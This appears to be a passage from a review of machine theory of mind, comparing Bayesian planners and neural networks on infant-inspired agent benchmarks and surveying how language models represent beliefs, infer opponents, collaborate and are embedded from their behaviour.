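*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) builds the missing expectations into a model called HBToM. Each agent has an efficiency β and a list θ of probabilities for choosing each object. In each trial, the agent picks a reachable object as its goal according to θ, then chooses its actions by the exponential rule from Bayesian theory of mind, under which agents with a larger β err less. If a step towards the goal saves two units of cost over the only alternative, an agent with β = 0.8 takes it with probability 0.83 and one with β = 0.2 with probability 0.60. Ten such steps in a row are about 27 times as likely under the higher β, so HBToM can quickly infer whether an agent is efficient.

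HBToM learns preferences by counting. With two objects and a flat prior, eight trips to the blue object raise the predicted probability that the agent will choose blue on the next trial from 1/2 to 9/10. Going to the red object then shifts the inferred distribution over goals by 0.9, compared with 0.1 for going to blue and 0.5 for a new agent going to either object. HBToM converts this shift into a plausibility score with a logistic function. Using the published weights, and treating greater surprise as less plausible, as the paper intends, the scores are about 0.01 for red, 0.99 for blue and 0.51 for the new agent. These scores are enough to pass both the Preference and the Multi-agent tasks.

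HBToM also measures surprise at the agent's efficiency and at its individual movements, and multiplies the three plausibilities. It scored 96.0 per cent on Efficient Action and between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent on the other four sets.

These scores show that a planner with the right concepts is enough to solve the tasks, but the comparison with the networks is uneven. HBToM received the exact positions of everything from data files, and its designers wrote the rules for keys, locks and barriers by hand. They also tuned its plausibility scores on 220 synthetic episodes that resembled the test and included implausible outcomes, which the benchmark's training set lacks. Most importantly, HBToM allows only objects, not places, as possible goals. This avoids the ambiguity in the Preference task, but it means HBToM would misinterpret an agent that wanted to stand near the door.

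### Later neural models

Two later networks improved on the original three, but on different tasks. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) used a video transformer. *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, which represents each frame as a graph of the agent, objects and barriers, linked by their spatial relations, and uses a transformer to summarise each familiarisation trial. The graph gives IRENE some built-in structure, but it has no planner and no variable for the agent's goal.

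| Task | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient: obstacle changes | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental: barrier in the way | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

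The video transformer usually predicted that an agent would follow its preferred object, but it didn't connect the preference with that particular agent. Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE does make this connection. That is harder to accept because IRENE scored at chance on the Preference task, and a model that has learned an agent's preference should pass both tasks. Objects move during familiarisation in the Multi-agent task but stay put in the Preference task, so IRENE may learn a preference only when the trials separate the object from its location. It could also be responding to the new agent's appearance in some simpler way.

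*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) added eight tasks that focus more on causes. In one pair, a shape repeatedly travels to the same object, either setting off by itself or being knocked there by a spinner. The later movement is the same, but there is reason to expect only the shape that starts by itself to pursue the object when it swaps places with another object. Other tasks involve false beliefs, or agents that help and hinder each other.

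A transformer trained on both benchmarks' training episodes to predict the next frame had an average squared error of 0.00055 on validation videos, about a fifth of the average difference between successive frames. It did better on the original benchmark than the first three networks, but poorly on the new tasks. A model can evidently predict almost every pixel correctly and still be seriously wrong about why a shape moves, because the shape's choice of destination affects few pixels.

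HBToM has the best published results among these models on every BIB task set. All the networks were fairly small and learned from the benchmarks' own videos, so their scores don't show what a large model with much broader training could do.

### Built-in structure or broader training

The networks' failures have two main explanations. The networks may lack the right structure, such as separate variables for goals and a planner that connects goals to actions, or their training data may have been too narrow to teach them which expectations carry over to new situations.

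HBToM supports the first explanation, since it learns an agent's preference from only eight trials, without lengthy training. But its designers had already excluded the wrong hypotheses, so it can't show whether a network could learn from better data to exclude them.

The training data may explain the networks' poor results. The key task in training puts the barrier around the agent, whereas the test puts it around the object, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that this difference caused the poor scores on blocking barriers. They also found that networks trained to imitate agents did worse on BIB than on *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark by Tianmin Shu and colleagues from about the same time. Both benchmarks test whether a model expects agents to pursue objects efficiently, but *AGENT* holds out different parts of its data in turn, and its training and test scenes differ less. The lower scores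 on BIB fit the idea that the networks can handle small changes but not combine separate lessons. However, the tasks also differ in other ways that could affect the scores.

*AGENT* includes its own ToMnet, ToMnet-G, which uses a graph network like IRENE's and predicts the agent's whole path. Its surprise score is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. Shu and colleagues also built a Bayesian planner with a physics simulator, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the results on both benchmarks as evidence that planners generalise better than networks with little built-in structure. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on *AGENT* too, but couldn't reproduce the benchmark's models because the code wasn't available.

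Across every combination of the four training tasks, IRENE's score on Preference never moved by more than two percentage points, even when the task about choosing between nearby objects was added or removed. Leaving out the key task raised the score for barriers that weren't in the way from 52.4 to 92.7 per cent. A network trained without the key task can predict that the agent will go straight to the object.

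Changing the architecture but not the data had larger effects. When Bortoletto and colleagues replaced IRENE's transformer with an LSTM, its score on the Multi-agent task fell to chance. When they kept only the links between adjacent things, the Multi-agent score rose to 98.2 per cent, but the score for taking a new shortest path fell from 98.1 to 31.7. The video transformer scored 80.8 per cent on Preference, which also suggests that the existing episodes contain enough information for some networks to learn from.

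The two explanations are closely connected because the training episodes are compatible with several rules for what agents will do in a new room, and a network's structure influences which one it learns. Better data could rule out the wrong rules, and a better structure could make the network less likely to learn them. A direct test would be to train one of these networks on rooms where two distant objects often swap places, then test it with new objects and layouts. Neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues ran that experiment.

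Doering and colleagues provide the closest thing to a controlled test of structure. They compared three networks with the same encoders and trajectories. The first learned only to predict the agent's destination. The second also learned to estimate the agent's beliefs and desires from labels. The third had the same labels, but its destination predictor received only those estimates and the current path. The table shows how often each was right for familiar agents with new combinations of false beliefs, alongside a Bayesian planner:

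| Model | After half the path | After the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Destination only | 26.3% | 41.3% |
| With belief and desire labels | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| With labels and explicit estimates as input | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| Bayesian planner | 34.0% | 94.4% |

The labels alone helped a little, and making the network use the explicit estimates helped more. The planner has a large lead at the end because it uses the fact that agents take nearly shortest paths, and because the networks average over the whole path, which dilutes the information about where the agent has arrived.

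The predictions depended mostly on the estimates of desire. Removing them lowered accuracy substantially, while removing the beliefs did not. The researchers also replaced an agent's estimated preferences with those typical of another activity, such as getting food instead of attending class. The predicted probability of going somewhere suited to the new activity rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and by about 34 when they used an artificial preference for that activity alone. Editing a belief had an effect of only a point or two, although that edit concerned a single destination rather than a whole category. A network can evidently learn a usable representation of what an agent wants when someone supplies the right labels and categories. Here the categories were exactly those the simulator used to generate the behaviour, a match that researchers can't arrange for people.

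## Language models as encoders of other agents

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, without labels like those that Doering and colleagues supplied. Much of that text describes what people do, often along with what they think or want, which recordings of behaviour don't include. Given a written account of the stranger's first hour in the kitchen, a language model can often sensibly predict where the stranger will look for the salt, although nobody trained it to model cooks.

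A dedicated encoder such as the ToMnet's character net takes trajectories from one kind of environment, in a fixed format, and outputs eight numbers, called e_char, that represent the agent. A language model accepts any record that someone can put into words, but its designers set aside none of its billions of parameters for representing agents. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 1,920 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and any of them might carry information about an agent. Researchers therefore have to search for the agent's representation in the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes from the text at each layer. They can also ask the model what the agent believes, which they can't do with e_char.

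### Beliefs in the hidden states

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories about people who do or don't notice a change. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story came with a statement about the situation, such as what the pitcher contains. They fitted linear probes to every attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character would think so.

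Many attention heads encoded what was true. Most probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. "Oat milk" matches Noor's belief only if she missed the swap, and "almond milk" only if she saw it. A linear probe can't detect this match by adding separate signals for the milk and for what Noor saw, so these heads must already have combined the two.

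Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with "the character thinks so, but it's false". The table shows how often two models chose the right one of two answers about a character's belief:

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
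| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Changing the representation changed the models' answers, which shows a causal effect that a probe alone can't establish. Mistral's gain was real, since it got both versions of a story right nearly twice as often. DeepSeek hardly improved on that measure. The intervention mostly made it more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, whether or not the story supported this.

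*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used a gridworld to find similar heads in a model that processes video. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later probing across several model families suggests that belief representations become more reliable with model size and with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

### How the model finds the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B retrieves a character's belief. In their stories, one character fills a container with beer and another fills a different container with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. In one example, the right answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned. The researchers also ran the model on another story, where the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned,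 and copied the hidden state at the final token from that run into the original run.

Copying the hidden state from a layer after the 56th changed the answer to tea. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, which is not the right answer to either story. The hidden state at those layers evidently contained a pointer to the first drink, which the model used to retrieve whichever drink came first in the original story. If the story says that one character can watch the other, the model uses a further lookup to add what the watched character did. These tests used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly, so they help explain how it reaches correct answers but don't measure how often it does.

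Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used shorter texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small set of directions in the hidden state that holds the colour. When they replaced the contents of these directions with those from another example, the model answered with that example's colour. The swap worked almost as well on questions about the real cup as on questions about Anna, and 89 to 95 per cent of the effect carried over, so these directions don't mark the colour as a belief. The model separates belief from reality at the question, where other directions select which of the two colours to report.

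As controls, they randomised the order of the clauses, so that repeating the last colour would fail, and included two colours, so that copying the only one available would fail too. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94 per cent when the text contained one colour but only 28 per cent when it contained two. On the simpler task of working out a belief from what a character saw, the three models of that size failed or depended on word order, while three with 7 billion parameters succeeded.

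The part of a language model that handles false beliefs may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared Sally-Anne stories with two other tasks. One involves a photograph of a food truck, which still shows the old street after the truck has moved. The other involves Python code, where `b` keeps the old contents of a list when `a` changes if it was created with `b = a.copy()`, but not with `b = a`. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads mattered for detecting an outdated belief, photograph or copy, and their effects in the belief and code tasks had a correlation of 0.90.

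The researchers then steered 22 of these heads during the belief task and measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. A direction taken from belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits, one from photographs by 23.2 and one from code by 15.6. The same directions shuffled among the heads shifted it by less than one. Transfer from belief to code was weaker, with the belief direction having 36 per cent of the effect of code's own direction.

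In the debate over chimpanzees, a belief variable was supposed to connect many kinds of evidence with many kinds of behaviour. These heads connect even more, since they also respond to records that belong to nobody. A sceptic can reasonably call them a detector for outdated information. The model could still be attributing beliefs, because people may also do so partly with general-purpose machinery, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has other circuits specific to beliefs. Each of their stories tests only one character's belief, so the results can't show how the model would keep Alice's outdated record apart from Bob's.

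### When the stories contain a shortcut

A model can also answer questions about such stories correctly by using a rule that has nothing to do with beliefs. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) audited eight theory-of-mind datasets by asking a language model to propose simple rules and testing them on held-out questions. Four of the datasets had serious shortcuts. In one of them, Hi-ToM, the answer is usually the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule answers 95 per cent of all the dataset's questions correctly, and 99 per cent of those that nest three or four beliefs inside one another.

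The researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, which has shortcuts, and on OpenToM, which passed the audit. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct answers, with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, either with or without written reasoning first:

| Training method | ExploreToM, 3B | ExploreToM, 7B | OpenToM, 3B | OpenToM, 7B |
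|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 62.0% | 40.6% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 95.8% | 77.4% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement, no reasoning | 95.8% | 96.1% | 60.1% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 94.3% | 83.0% | 89.1% |

On OpenToM, the larger model did better with every method, and written reasoning helped. On ExploreToM, the benefit of size almost disappeared, and the method with reasoning came last. A researcher with only the ExploreToM results would have picked the wrong method and concluded that a larger model was not worth the money. The loss of the size effect is clear, but the change in ranking depends on differences of two or three points near the ceiling.

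Training on ExploreToM also made the models worse at Hi-ToM. The larger model's score fell from 43.6 per cent to between 34 and 35 per cent. Hi-ToM has its own shortcut, so part of that fall may come from applying the rule learned from ExploreToM to Hi-ToM.

Zhong and colleagues found that questions about beliefs were especially prone to shortcuts when they only required tracking where things were. Questions about intentions were much less prone to them. Nearly all the probing studies above use location-tracking belief questions, which is why controls like those of Steele and colleagues are so important.

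### Inferring an opponent from its moves

Games are closer than stories to what a dedicated encoder does, because the model has to infer hidden facts from the other player's moves instead of being told what a character saw. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on such games. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent follows fixed probabilities that the model doesn't know. The others involve a hidden poker card or a player who secretly lacks a word that everyone else has.

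Linear probes on the model's hidden state, taken just before it chose its move, did better than the model's stated answer in four of five tests. The fifth test, on the secret word, required a cruder probe. A linear predictor trained on the raw game record did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which can be done by counting past moves. But it stayed near chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent belonged to, so the model had done some inference of its own on that task.

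The estimates got worse over long games. If one type plays A with probability 0.8 and another with 0.4, every A should double the odds in favour of the first type, in any round. The decoded beliefs moved by about the right amount early on but by too little later. By round 10, their correlation with the correct updates was less than half its initial value.

There is less evidence about whether models represent what the opponent wants. Sahin and colleagues say their results don't cover desires or intentions. The closest test is a version of the game in which the two types have different payoffs, so the model must work out how each would play before it can tell them apart. Probe accuracy was above 75 per cent for the larger models when the prompt gave each type's probabilities directly. When the prompt gave payoffs instead, accuracy was below 65 per cent and sometimes close to guessing. That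 version also requires a longer calculation, so the drop may reflect the extra steps more than any special difficulty with desires.

The models made poor use of what they had inferred about their opponents. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Steering the hidden state towards a different opponent moved the model's choices in the expected direction about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Matiisen and colleagues' results with small agents raised the same concern, and here the lost earnings were measured.

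Probing requires access to a model's internals, so all of these figures describe open models. Several of those models are from 2024, and the figures may understate what the best models now represent. The evidence for frontier models is mostly behavioural. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that small changes in format still disrupt their performance and that they don't always act suitably on correct predictions about someone.

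### Recognising a teammate from play

The researchers behind TransAM have also tried a language model as the observer in Overcooked. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, trained five types of teammate with different rewards and a best response to each. Their system, ReCollab, then works as follows:

1. It watches the teammate for a fixed period at the start of the game and computes statistics, such as how long the teammate stays near the plates and how often it uses the pots.
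2. It describes the most informative statistics in words, next to a rubric that gives their typical values for each type.
3. It turns the description into a vector and retrieves the five most similar descriptions from a database of labelled games.
4. The language model receives the description, the rubric and the retrieved examples, and names the type.
5. The controlled agent plays the best response to that type for the rest of the game.

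The table gives accuracy and average return in three kitchens. PLASTIC is a form of type-based reasoning. The last row is for an agent that was given the right type.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| Language model without retrieval | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
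| ReCollab | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| True type supplied | –, 188 | –, 272 | –, 188 |

Without retrieval, the language model did worse than logistic regression, a very simple classifier, in every kitchen. With retrieval, it was the most accurate method in two of the three kitchens, but the added accuracy brought little extra reward. In Asymmetric Advantage it earned less than logistic regression despite recognising more teammates, and in Coordination Ring its six-point lead was far smaller than the variation between runs.

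It is also unclear how much the language model contributes to ReCollab. People designed the statistics, and the five retrieved games come with their correct labels. A simple vote among those labels might do as well, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Like TALENTS, ReCollab recognises only known types, and since it decides on a type only once, it can't respond to a teammate who changes.

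Language models can also work together by talking, with no classifier in between. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 6 × 6 mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, using either the full map or two partial maps that each hid about half the squares. It then worked with a second copy of itself. Each copy received one of the partial maps, and both had to agree on every move. A pair's score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal. For example, a pair that ends two steps from the goal in a maze with an eight-step shortest route scores 0.75.

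Working alone, most of the models could solve the mazes at least partly, and half were nearly perfect with the full map. Almost all did reliably worse in pairs. Only about a third did much worse when they had to combine two maps alone, so combining maps doesn't explain the drop in pairs. Small distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones, tended to drop the most.

Raileanu and colleagues' method assumed that the partner would act as the agent itself would. That assumption was as true as it can be in these pairs, but it didn't help enough. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. The copies had the same policy but had settled on different conventions, and neither checked what the other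 meant.

Stronger models such as o3 opened by defining a coordinate system and asking for the missing squares. Having a strong model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over recovered much of the lost performance. Pairs that established such common ground generally scored higher, though this is a correlation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be quite different in size for current ones.

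### Embedding the language models themselves

A language model can be the modelled agent as well as the observer. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, embed models from their answers alone, without access to their weights. They give every model the same questions and use a separate network to turn each answer into a vector. Stacking model i's answer vectors gives a matrix X_i, and the distance between two models is

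D_ij = ‖X_i − X_j‖

The method then gives each model a point ψ_i in a space with few dimensions, chosen to minimise

Σ_ij (‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖ − D_ij)²

Models that give similar answers are close together in the latent space. A new model's benchmark score is predicted from the scores of nearby models outside its family, without grading the new model's answers.

With four questions from a medical exam, the embedding's average error was 9.7 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for grading those four answers and 13.1 for guessing the average score of all models. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 64 mathematics questions, the embedding did worse than grading the answers, with an error of 7.0 points compared with 3.9. A vector for a mathematical solution probably reflects its wording more than whether the result is right. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached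 Responses* (2026) extends the approach to models that have answered different questions.

Answers to exam questions say little about how a model behaves as an agent. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, use recorded trajectories instead. For each recorded action a_t and the history h_t before it, they calculate how probable the action is under agent i's policy, then subtract the agent's average:

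z_i,t = log π_i(a_t | h_t) − average over all recorded steps

(They also divide by the square root of the number of steps.) If one agent's log-probabilities for two actions are −0.2 and −1.8 and another's are −1.2 and −2.8, both get the values 0.8 and −0.8. The second agent assigns both actions lower probabilities, but the two agents agree on which action is more natural. The vector resembles the list of action probabilities that Wang and colleagues used for poker, but covers only recorded moves.

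Fujikawa and colleagues embedded 100 models using 500 trajectories from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. The embeddings predicted success on new ALFWorld tasks with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. On a set of web tasks, size predicted success better than the embeddings did. Models with similar embeddings took more similar sequences of actions than models with similar success rates did, even when the models came from different developers. The embeddings therefore contain some information about how an agent works in addition to how well it performs.

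Like other policy embeddings, this one cannot distinguish two agents that differ only in situations missing from the recordings. It also needs the probability of each recorded action, which is unavailable for many commercial models.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement by working from what agents did. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 80 models, including recent commercial ones, and analysed a sample of 27,803. After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, they kept only features that were stable, consistent across tasks and different between models. Six traits summarise these features: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Unlike the numbers in e_char, each trait has a meaning a person can check, but all six describe style rather than goals.

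The models' descriptions of themselves on a standard personality questionnaire would have been much easier to collect, but were almost unrelated to these traits. Even self-reported extraversion and energetic behaviour had a correlation of only 0.07.
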